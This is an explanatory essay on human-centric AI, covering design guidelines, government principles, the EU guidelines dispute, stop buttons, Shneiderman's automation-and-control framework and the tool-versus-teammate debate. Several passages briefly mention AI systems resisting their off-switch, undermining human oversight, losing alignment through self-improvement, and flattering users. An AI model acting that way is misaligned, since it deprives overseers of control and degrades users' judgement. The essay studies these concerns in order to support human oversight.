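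Microsoft kept its 18 guidelines and built a toolkit around them. Its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* directs teams to a library of examples for each guideline and a workbook for deciding which guidelines to apply. IBM now has six principles for generative AI. Syntaxstream's *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction* lists them beside Google's and Microsoft's guidance. Universities still teach Microsoft's material. Mutlu, who lectures on interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, gives students a checklist from the toolkit and warns them that highly automated systems make "invisible decisions".

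## 2019–2021: "Human-centric" AI in international policy

While Google and Microsoft were advising product designers, governments wanted principles for whole societies, and most of them chose the word "human-centric". Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, had already used the term as a brand in 2015, when it announced its "Human Centric AI Zinrai".

Japan's Cabinet Office published *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019, the first of six official texts. In April a group of experts chosen by the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued ethics guidelines, and the Commission backed them the same day in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in May, and the G20 group of large economies followed in June. In April 2021 the Commission proposed its AI Act, the only one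 of the six texts meant to become binding law. That November UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

| Text | What it required | On advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, March 2019 | AI must respect human rights and "expand the abilities of people", who decide for themselves how to use it | Warns against over-dependence on AI |
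| EU guidelines and communication, April 2019 | AI should serve "humanity and the common good", respect fundamental rights and stay under human oversight | One short paragraph on long-term concerns |
| OECD, May 2019 | "Human-centred values" mean the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Nothing specific |
| G20, June 2019 | A "human-centered approach", with principles taken from the OECD | Nothing specific |
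| AI Act proposal, April 2021 | Rules should be "human centric", so that people can trust AI to be safe and lawful | People must be able to stop high-risk systems |
| UNESCO, November 2021 | AI must respect human rights and dignity, and "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" | People may cede control in limited contexts, but the decision to do so stays with them |

Human rights appear throughout the table. Japan's version is the closest to augmentation, because it presents AI as a tool that lets people be more creative and do more challenging work. In Europe, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) derives ethical principles from rights in the EU treaties, then practical values from those principles. In its example, every person has dignity, or inherent worth, so people should be free to make choices about their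 own lives, and to choose freely they need enough information to give or refuse consent. A hospital that followed this reasoning would tell patients that an AI assistant helped schedule their operations.

Most of these governments also expected human-centric AI to be good for business. The European experts reasoned that people adopt technology they trust and trust technology that respects their rights, so "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" would help European companies compete. The OECD's members called for a human-centric approach and for preserving "economic incentives to innovate" in the same sentence. The prospect of more business gives companies a reason to care about rights, but only if people trust the systems that deserve it. In Microsoft's later surveys, just reading that an explanation was available raised people's trust, so a supplier might gain trust that its system doesn't deserve.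 Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, rejected the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense". In an op-ed excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he argued that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy.

### How the wording spread

Japan and the EU seem to have arrived at the term "human-centric" independently. The Japanese council that drafted the principles already had the term in its name in 2018. Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* examines the minutes of the council's eight meetings that year. The European draft did not appear until 18 December 2018. Japan's final text cites that draft for its definition of AI, not for the term "human-centric".

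The Europeans took their ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose lead author was the philosopher Luciano Floridi. AI4People had condensed dozens of earlier principles into five. Four (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be fair) came from medical ethics, and the fifth was that AI should be explainable. The documents it surveyed included the 2017 Asilomar principles from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting on AI risk. AI risk research therefore had a small, indirect influence on European human-centric AI from the start.

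Japan hosted the G20 in 2019 and planned to ask the other members to adopt its own AI rules, according to the Science and Technology Office Tokyo's *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*. The G20 instead reproduced the OECD's principles, so a text negotiated mainly among democracies won the support of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia within weeks. That support committed these governments to little, since the G20 called the principles non-binding and each government could decide for itself what a human-centered approach involved. The OECD's online catalogue entry *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* now lists "Human-centred values and fairness" among the OECD principles that Japan's text addresses, so officials evidently treat the two phrases as near equivalents.

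In April 2019 the Commission described AI as a tool that has to serve people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. Almost the same sentence appears in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act and in the final Act. UNESCO relied less on the label "human-centric" and more on human rights law. It also made the flourishing of the environment one of its central values, which is slightly at odds with putting humans at the centre.

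### The European dispute over long-term risks

The EU's guidelines are the only text of this period whose drafters are known to have argued over advanced AI. The European Commission set up the drafting group in June 2018, according to its coordinator's account, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). The group's 52 members came from companies, universities and campaign groups. One was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which reports that two of its staff also contributed advice.

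In the December 2018 draft, the group included a section on "potential longer-term concerns" and warned readers that it had been "highly controversial" among the members. A footnote described an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system not limited to one kind of task, that builds more powerful successors without supervision. Such a system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of improvement. Yudkowsky had worked on this problem since the early 2000s, and it now appeared in a document about human-centric AI.

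| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| How serious | The probability may be very low, but the harm could be very high | The impact could be high, and developments are uncertain |
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI, each with its own footnote | One footnote, which lists these and similar ideas and adds that many people think them unrealistic |
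| How an AI might go wrong | Self-improvement could break its alignment with human values | No explanation |
| What to do | Spend resources on reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Reassess the subject regularly |

Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, drew on interviews with members to report what happened in between. Floridi and Virginia Dignum, who works on AI ethics, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Metzinger, who had helped write the section, conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. A paragraph survived, along with the footnote that Klöver and Fanta quote, so they overstate the change when they say that the section disappeared completely. But the final text no longer explained why anyone was worried.

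Metzinger also objected to the loss of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been asked to define them. After several workshops they proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automated identification of people by their faces and AI that conceals what it is. Industry representatives pressed for the term to be removed. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, half the group, and four experts in ethics. In his slides for a talk at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines. This was nearly true of the final guidelines, which treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute but don't name any use of AI that those rights would rule out.

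Metzinger lost both disputes, but to different opponents. Companies objected to the red lines. The two people said to have threatened to leave over long-term risks were an ethicist and a philosopher, so that dispute resembles the one between AI ethics and AI risk research more than it does a lobbying campaign. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes mainly from Metzinger's side and the article includes no reply from Floridi or Dignum. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but the two had worked together on passages that the group left out.

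Opinions of the guidelines varied less than the quarrel might suggest. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby in Brussels, called them a breakthrough in its statement *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). Access Now, a digital rights organisation, urged the Commission to draw the missing red lines itself. Even Metzinger, who accused companies of using ethical debate to delay regulation, called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

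The Commission's 2021 proposal brought back the red lines, banning social scoring by public authorities and most police use of live facial recognition in public places. It proposed nothing comparable on long-term risks. The experts had written in December 2018 that all AI was still limited to particular domains and that self-improving AGI seemed to belong to "the very distant future". This view was common at the time and gave legislators little reason to plan for general-purpose systems, which the proposal did not regulate.

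### Human oversight and the stop button

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists human oversight as one of the final guidelines' seven requirements. The experts distinguished three forms of it. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision, though the experts thought this was often impossible or undesirable. A human *on the loop* can intervene during design and then monitors the system as it runs. A human *in command* watches the system's wider effects and decides when, or whether, to use it. At the hospital, a charge nurse who approves each change to the roster is in the loop, a supervisor who watches the changes on a screen is on the loop, and the board, which can cancel the contract, is in command.

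The AI Act proposal made oversight a legal duty for systems it classed as high-risk, including those that allocate tasks to workers. The hospital's assistant would probably have qualified. Under Article 14, its supplier would have to design it so that the people in charge could understand its limits, override its output, halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and guard against automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on a machine. Researchers who study how people work with machines had documented this habit for decades before it appeared in the draft law.

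The Commission's lawyers assumed that a machine would leave its stop button alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had asked in the off-switch game why it would. The assumption was reasonable for the scheduling tools of 2021, which could not interfere with the button and had no plans that would require it, but it is weaker for an agent that can run code and reach other systems.

The House of Lords Library, summarising an international report on AI safety, describes how people could lose control of AI passively, when they stop exercising proper oversight, or actively, when AI systems themselves undermine that oversight. The human-centric texts of 2019 to 2021 were mostly about passive loss of control, even where they didn't use the term. Japan's council feared a society overly dependent on AI, and UNESCO's members agreed that, as a rule, people should not cede decisions about life and death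 to machines. Russell's worry that people would let machines run everything and grow feeble would have fitted into either text, but his worry about machines that resist correction would have fitted only into the short European paragraph.

### "Human-centric" beside "catastrophic"

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". It also warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one possible source. Few earlier official texts had used both vocabularies, and none of those had the backing of so many governments. The declaration doesn't explain how the two fit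 together. Alignment could be a condition for reaching the goal of "human-centric" AI, or diplomats may have merged two separate lists.

EU legislators were then finishing the AI Act, and they copied the phrase about control and alignment into an explanatory passage of the final law, adopted in 2024. The Act's first article lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes, and another passage refers to the expert group's seven requirements from 2019. New chapters cover general-purpose models and require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, lists loss of control, a concern the expert group had cut down to a paragraph in 2019, among the risks they should examine.

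The OECD revised its principles in May 2024. It removed "human-centred values" from the title of one principle but kept the phrase in the text, next to human rights and democratic values. More significantly, while the 2019 version treated a safe system as one that worked properly, the revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways.

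The older disagreement continued. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that campaigns on algorithms and rights, says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously, but that talk of superintelligence gets outsized attention while present models already need urgent regulation. This is a milder position than a threat to resign. The argument had moved from whether policy should address long-term risks at all to how much weight it should give them.

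### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on one core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) explains that he feared a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The EU's expert group had put much the same scenario in a footnote eight years earlier, when its members could not agree how much concern it deserved.

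The warning came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its leaders had written to Burnham the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. To show how far companies had automated their research, they noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares.

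Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

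The first guardrail combines the two traditions. Its first requirement, that AI "does what we want", is alignment in plain terms. Its second, that people can notice an error and intervene, is what HCI researchers had asked of designers since the 1980s. If the institute is right, no developer can yet promise to meet the first requirement. Governments could sign a commitment to it in 2027 and be unable to tell whether anyone had kept it, so the compact's value would depend mostly on the second requirement and on the independent checks.

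Burnham's principle is also narrower than the principles the G20 endorsed in 2019. Those protected people from discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair treatment at work, whoever controlled the system. A hospital manager could have complete control of an assistant that still gave the worst shifts to the nurses least able to complain. Britain has yet to settle the details that will determine whether the compact covers such cases. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

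## 2020–2023: Shneiderman's case for high automation with high human control

Officials who promised human control over AI rarely explained how a designer should provide it. Ben Shneiderman, who had debated Pattie Maes over software agents in 1997, worked out a detailed answer. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued that designers should build machines that do a great deal while people stay in charge of them. He thought designers were wrong to assume that people must give up some control whenever a machine does more.

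He traced the assumption to a list of ten levels of automation by two engineers at MIT. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Suppose the hospital's assistant has to move an operation because the surgeon is ill. The ten levels would look roughly like this:

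| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The scheduler works it all out |
| 2 | Lists every possible new slot |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Moves the operation if the scheduler approves |
| 6 | Gives the scheduler ten minutes to object, then moves it |
| 7 | Moves it, then tells the scheduler |
| 8 | Moves it, and tells the scheduler only if asked |
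| 9 | Moves it, and tells the scheduler only if it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the scheduler |

The idea spread from undersea arms to self-driving cars, for which the Society of Automotive Engineers adopted a similar scale with six levels. Shneiderman admitted that he had repeated the one-dimensional view in his writing. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the levels an "unproductive" basis for planning research.

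### Two axes instead of one

Shneiderman replaced the line with a square. One axis measures how much the computer does, and the other how much control people have.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano, bicycle | Digital camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone's camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands. The user sees the picture before taking it and can tap the screen to correct the focus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. A driver can't control an airbag during a crash, so people have to control it beforehand, through design and testing, and afterwards, by monitoring how airbags perform across many cars. Automation would defeat the purpose of playing the piano, because people play for the pleasure of getting better at it.

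The top right corner is often, but not always, the goal. Shneiderman recommends it for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. Once conditions are standard, as in a lift shaft, the computer can take over more of the work.

His most detailed example is a pump that gives pain relief to hospital patients. He describes four designs:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
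| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. The pump blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over a few hours | The patient squeezes the trigger, and software chooses a safe dose and explains the limits. Hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control center |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | Software chooses the doses from sensor readings, the time of day and the patient's activity |

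The example gives a good reason for combining high automation with high human control. The top right design relies on the patient to judge the pain, which sensors can't measure, and on automation to calculate a safe dose of morphine, which the patient can't do.

To combine high automation with high human control, Shneiderman recommended direct manipulation, as he had since the 1980s, with feedback after every step. He admired lifts, where a button lights up when pressed, a display shows the lift approaching, and firefighters can override the normal controls. He also criticised Google's guidebook for making teams choose between automation and augmentation, though he noted that it allowed both.

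### The Boeing 737 MAX and the danger of too much control

Shneiderman marked two edges of the square as dangerous. The far right edge represents excessive automation, and his main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

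"Excessive automation" seems the wrong name for the MCAS failure. MCAS had a narrow job, and a pacemaker does more without human input. The pilots needed to know that the software existed and how to take over from it, so the case is better evidence for Shneiderman's separate axis of control than for a limit on automation.

The opposite danger is excessive human control, which lets people make fatal mistakes. Shneiderman's remedies are mostly interlocks, which block an action under certain conditions. A breath test can keep a drunk driver's car from starting. Automatic controls stop train drivers from speeding on curves, and a jet's reverse thrust works only once a gauge in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

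These cases deliberately bring back the old trade-off between automation and human control. The drunk driver has less control because the car does more. The pain pump likewise gives no dose to a patient who squeezes the trigger too soon. Shneiderman's plan for cars raises a related difficulty. He expected drivers to need less control over time, while regional centers like those for air traffic would supervise thousands of cars. Human control would stay high, but somebody other than the driver would have it. A single axis for "human control" can't show who has the control, which matters a good deal to a nurse whose manager controls the roster.

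### Are automation and control independent?

Whether high automation can coexist with high human control depends partly on what counts as automation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines a level of automation as the amount of control or authority that people grant an AI system for a task. Under that definition, more automation means less human control, whatever the design. Shneiderman instead measures automation by how much work the machine does, so both can be high, just as a taxi driver does all the driving while the passenger chooses the destination.

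Sheridan and Verplank's list mixes the amount of automation with the amount of human control. From level 1 to level 5, the hospital assistant does more of the work while the scheduler keeps the decision. From level 5 to level 10, the assistant does the same work, finding a slot and moving the operation, but the scheduler gradually loses the chance to stop the move or even hear about it. On Shneiderman's square, the list would run along the top edge and then down the right-hand side, with level 5 at the corner he recommends. The path along the top should probably slope down a little, since an assistant that shows only three slots has already ruled out the others.

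Experiments on dividing work between people and machines give mixed support to Shneiderman's case. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation, and they tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that when people and a computer generated options together, they did significantly worse than either did alone. It therefore matters which steps people keep, and giving them a share of every step is a poor way to keep them in control.

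*Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023) points out that a single system can combine different levels of control and automation in different features, so a whole product may not have one place on the square either. The hospital assistant might send reminders by itself, suggest rosters and leave the choice of surgeon entirely to people.

There is no agreed way to measure how much automation and human control even a single feature has. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) calls the framework revolutionary and its two axes independent, then gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low automation and low control. But Shneiderman's lecture slides present spelling correction as a "supertool", his name for technology that gives people more power and leaves them in charge. He acknowledged in 2020 that the field needed objective measures. Without them, a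 supplier can claim that its product combines high automation with high human control, and a critic can't easily prove otherwise.

The most defensible version of Shneiderman's claim is that, in many tasks, more automation need not mean less human control. To stay in control, a person needs time to step in and enough knowledge to judge what the machine is doing. If either is missing, the person may have very little control, however many options the interface offers.

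### When the system is faster or knows more

Shneiderman's examples include systems that act too fast for people to intervene. High-speed trading programs have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers could often repair the damage afterward because the programs left logs and trades can be reversed. Control after the fact wouldn't work for a missile, because a strike can't be reversed.

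The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and researchers and campaigners concerned about weapons use it to mean more than having a person at the controls. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say it requires people to understand a system's decisions, be able to intervene effectively, and be traceably responsible for the results. They acknowledge that autonomous systems already act too fast for direct supervision and are often hard to understand. One answer, from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is that a system can remain under human control without anyone directly operating it if it responds to people's reasons for and against an action and someone takes responsibility for how it works.

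Liu and Xu suggest dividing authority by risk. AI could handle routine tasks by itself and make proposals under supervision when the risk is moderate. When the risk is high, it could only support a human decision. The hospital could use this rule for most of its scheduling, but the rule would forbid airbags, which make a life-or-death decision without human involvement. Shneiderman's framework is better suited to such fast decisions because it allows full computer control when a person couldn't react in time, with the requirement of much more testing.

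An AI's superior knowledge is harder to deal with, because a person with plenty of time can still judge badly. Suppose the hospital assistant proposes 100 changes and 95 are good. A nurse reviews them all and rejects three of the five bad ones, but she also rejects ten of the good ones because she can't see what the assistant based them on.

| | Bad changes that go ahead | Good changes blocked | Total errors |
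|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Nurse reviews every change | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Her control more than doubles the number of errors, but it still reduces the total harm if a bad change does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as blocking a good one. As the assistant improves, bad changes become rarer and harder to spot, so the case for reviewing every change weakens. If she responds by approving everything, her control becomes nominal. Showing her the information the assistant has could let her reject fewer good changes.

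Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers may consider the operator too unreliable to keep, yet still leave the operator the leftover jobs that Licklider had described. Shneiderman accepts that people lose skills they may need when automation fails, and that they struggle to stay alert with little to do. He lists both problems among the difficult remaining questions, and his framework doesn't solve them.

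### Supertools instead of teammates

In 2022 Shneiderman expanded the argument into a book, *Human-Centered AI*. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the book and its related papers, Shneiderman (2022) distinguishes between two goals of AI research, emulating human behavior and building useful applications. He considers both valuable but thinks designers go wrong when they carry ideas from the first into the second and make products resemble people. The book offers a replacement for each of four common images of AI.

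| Common image | Shneiderman's alternative | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool, which extends what its user can do | Camera controls, the Bloomberg Terminal for financial data |
| Teammate | Tele-bot, which a person operates from a distance | Mars rovers, the da Vinci surgical system |
| Assured autonomy | Control center, where people supervise automated work | Hospital monitoring rooms |
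| Social robot | Active appliance, which does a job without imitating a person | Dishwashers, thermostats, pacemakers |

In his article for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman shows how what a designer imagines can change the design. A designer who imagines a social robot might build one that clears an older person's table and carries the plates to the dishwasher. Shneiderman would put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that the person could slide the plates in without help. His slogan for the approach is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop."

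The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people work with machines, welcomed Shneiderman as a kindred spirit in its *Book Review* (2022). It also noted that its field had been making many of these points for 40 years, and would have liked him to cite more of its recent research. Each main part of the book ends with a "skeptic's corner" where Shneiderman discusses possible objections. The longest-running dispute is about the word "teammate".

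Shneiderman argued in 2020 that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". Many human factors researchers disagree. The National Academies say an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* observes that pilots still treat even an advanced autopilot as part of the plane's controls and use it much as people choose a floor in a lift. It argues that machines can now play a fuller part, whereas Shneiderman regards the lift as a model of good design.

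Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "responsibility". A machine can be responsible for a task, as when the hospital assistant finds a replacement for a sick surgeon, but it can't answer to the patient's family or lose its job if the replacement is wrong. Shneiderman fears that people who call the machine a colleague will forget this. The teaming researchers can reply that a system working beside people still has to share information, take turns and adapt when plans change, and that research on human teams is a sensible guide to how it should do so.

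Their definition has another problem, though. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* quotes a prominent version, under which a team exists only if the humans recognise the machine as a member. Designers who adopt it have a reason to make people see the machine as a colleague, whether or not that improves the work.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people who treat AI as a powerful tool assume it works reliably, so their organisation makes no time to check for mistakes or understand them. It recommends combining the tool view with communication and explanation. The objection is fair for language models, whose failures are much harder to predict than those of household appliances.

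Xu takes a middle position and treats AI as both tool and collaborator. In his framework, the person and the AI are two parts of one system, and each perceives the situation, interprets it, predicts what will happen next and can start an action. Xu considers Shneiderman's concern about losing human control valid, and his safeguard is that people keep final authority. The two men are therefore close in practice and differ only over initiative and language. Like the nurse's review, Xu's safeguard is weak when the AI is faster or better informed than the person in charge.

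Others have looked for new metaphors. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a "sidekick", which does work and helps others do it. Cooke and McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, discuss Nancy Cooke's suggestion that people treat machine teammates as members of another species. This fits the problem of responsibility fairly well, since a rescue dog can be part of a team while its handler is responsible for what it does. The debate was still open in 2025, when a journal published a set of essays called *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*

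### Is AI "just a tool"?

In a March 2026 keynote at a Seattle conference on how people search for information, Shneiderman called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed" (Shah and White, 2026, *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction*). A week later, in a post to his Google Group titled *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) described an exchange with Chirag Shah, one of the conference's organisers. He said he had written to Shah that people have goals and intentions, while any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)".

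A few months earlier, Shah and Lynda Tamine had argued that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" hides who is accountable. Shah agreed with Shneiderman about what AI is, but thought that "just a tool" could understate its effects. "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," he wrote, nor does it weaken their motivation to learn or obscure who deserves the credit. He thought AI systems do all three because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He preferred the term "supertool" and wished he had used it himself.

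Shneiderman's post cites some evidence for Shah's point, from research by Myra Cheng and colleagues on chatbots that flatter their users. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise, yet they rated the answers as better. A person can be fully in control of a chatbot, in the sense of choosing every question, and still come away with worse judgement, which neither of Shneiderman's axes measures.

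Shneiderman proposed putting a control panel beside the chat box. ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles that most users didn't know about, so a panel could display goals, tones and formats to choose from. People recognise an option on a screen more easily than they recall it, and Shneiderman expected users to take on more ambitious tasks as a result. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that was useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box. Such a competition would be a good test of Shneiderman's prediction.

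The panel gives people more control over what they ask for, but less over what an agent does over the next three hours. After the keynote, Ryen White, the conference's other organiser, asked how people could stay in control as AI takes on long, complex tasks. An HCI conference in Detroit scheduled Shneiderman and Maes to debate control and delegation again on 4 November 2026, this time in light of modern AI agents.

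### Four layers of governance

Shneiderman never thought an interface alone could make AI safe. He made 15 recommendations for governing AI. His keynote slides arrange the work in four layers, which would apply to the hospital roughly as follows.

| Layer | What it contributes | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Software team | Testing, checks for bias, and audit trails that record what the system did | The supplier logs every change the assistant makes |
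| Organisation | A safety culture, with reports of failures and near misses | Nurses report a roster that almost left a ward without cover |
| Industry | Independent audits, professional standards, insurance | An outside auditor compares the log with what happened to patients |
| Government | Regulation that still leaves room for innovation | A regulator decides what evidence the supplier must provide |

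Shneiderman has promoted audit trails more than any other part of his proposal. He wanted every robot to have a recorder like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could study failures and near misses. If the hospital assistant entered patients late, its log would look normal unless the hospital also recorded when patients came through the door. Managers pleased with the short recorded waits would have little reason to check, but an independent auditor would have more, so the outer layers can catch problems that the inner ones are likely to miss.

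HFES complained that much of this, such as how to investigate accidents, is not specific to AI. Shneiderman could fairly answer that he chose these methods because they already worked in aviation. But a flight recorder helps because engineers understand how the rest of the plane works, whereas they may be unable to explain a language model's actions even with a complete log of them.

Shneiderman also started a broader project to decide what researchers should do next. A group of 26 experts, led by Ozlem Garibay and Brent Winslow, worked on it for two years and published "Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges" in January 2023. According to HCI International's *Open Access White Paper* (2023), they agreed that AI should:

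- serve human well-being
- come from responsible design
- respect privacy
- follow human-centered design principles
- have appropriate governance and oversight
- respect people's cognitive capacities when it interacts with them

The list is a useful overview of the field and covers much more than Shneiderman's square, but it is less useful for choosing between designs. The fourth challenge, that human-centered AI should follow human-centered principles, is nearly circular, and control, which is central to Shneiderman's argument, has no heading of its own. The experts finished the work just as ChatGPT was reaching the public.

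The same conference organisation gave its 2026 medal for societal impact to Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international review of AI safety. Shneiderman introduced Bengio's keynote in Montreal that July. In HCI International's *Successful conclusion of HCII 2026* (2026), he praised Bengio's call for systems that are safe by design, and agreed with the goals of preventing intolerable harm and sharing AI's power and benefits. He thought these goals would be hard to achieve while profit drove the decisions of those in charge.

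## Why the two communities seldom met: venues, funding and methods

HCI researchers and AI risk researchers had rarely shared a stage before Shneiderman introduced Bengio in Montreal. They submitted their papers to different venues, relied on different funders and had different training, and each side had reasons to doubt the other's evidence.

### Where each side published

HCI's most prestigious outlet is CHI, the ACM's yearly conference on people and computers. Its sister conference, CSCW, covers how groups work together through technology, and the field also has journals. An HCI researcher publishing a study of the hospital's scheduling assistant would need the hospital's permission, an ethics board's approval and several weeks with the nurses. CHI papers are usually due in September for a conference the following spring, so the hospital might have replaced the assistant before the researcher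 presented the results.

An alignment researcher could test the same model in a simulated hospital within days. The researcher might then publish the results at a machine learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, on arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, or on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it. To collect enough AI safety papers, they had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

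Closely related ideas could appear at venues with few readers in common. Horvitz presented his rule for acting on uncertain guesses about a user's goals at CHI in 1999. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the assistance game, in which a robot is uncertain what a person wants, at NeurIPS in 2016.

The slowness of journals and conferences gave AI risk researchers a practical reason to avoid them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write. Their approach is sensible if that forecast is right, but the two communities disagreed about it.

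David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons for keeping their distance from academia: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy with other things. Krueger also told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

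The alignment forums offered quicker, more detailed and friendlier discussion than journals usually do, but they were hard for outsiders to join. Researchers become members of the Alignment Forum by earning the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and the moderators say that a job in alignment isn't enough. A professor who had spent 20 years testing how people supervise machines would still have had to start as a beginner.

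### Who paid

In the United States, much of HCI's public money comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its current call for proposals, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, still lists human-centered computing and "robust intelligence", its programme for AI, as two of 11 separate programmes. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice of the same call gives a total budget of $280 million. An even split, which NSF doesn't promise, would give human-centered computing about $25 million. A project can receive at most $1 million over four years, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants. NSF's *Human-Centered Computing and Education* includes among the aims to "amplify human capabilities", which is similar to Engelbart's aim.

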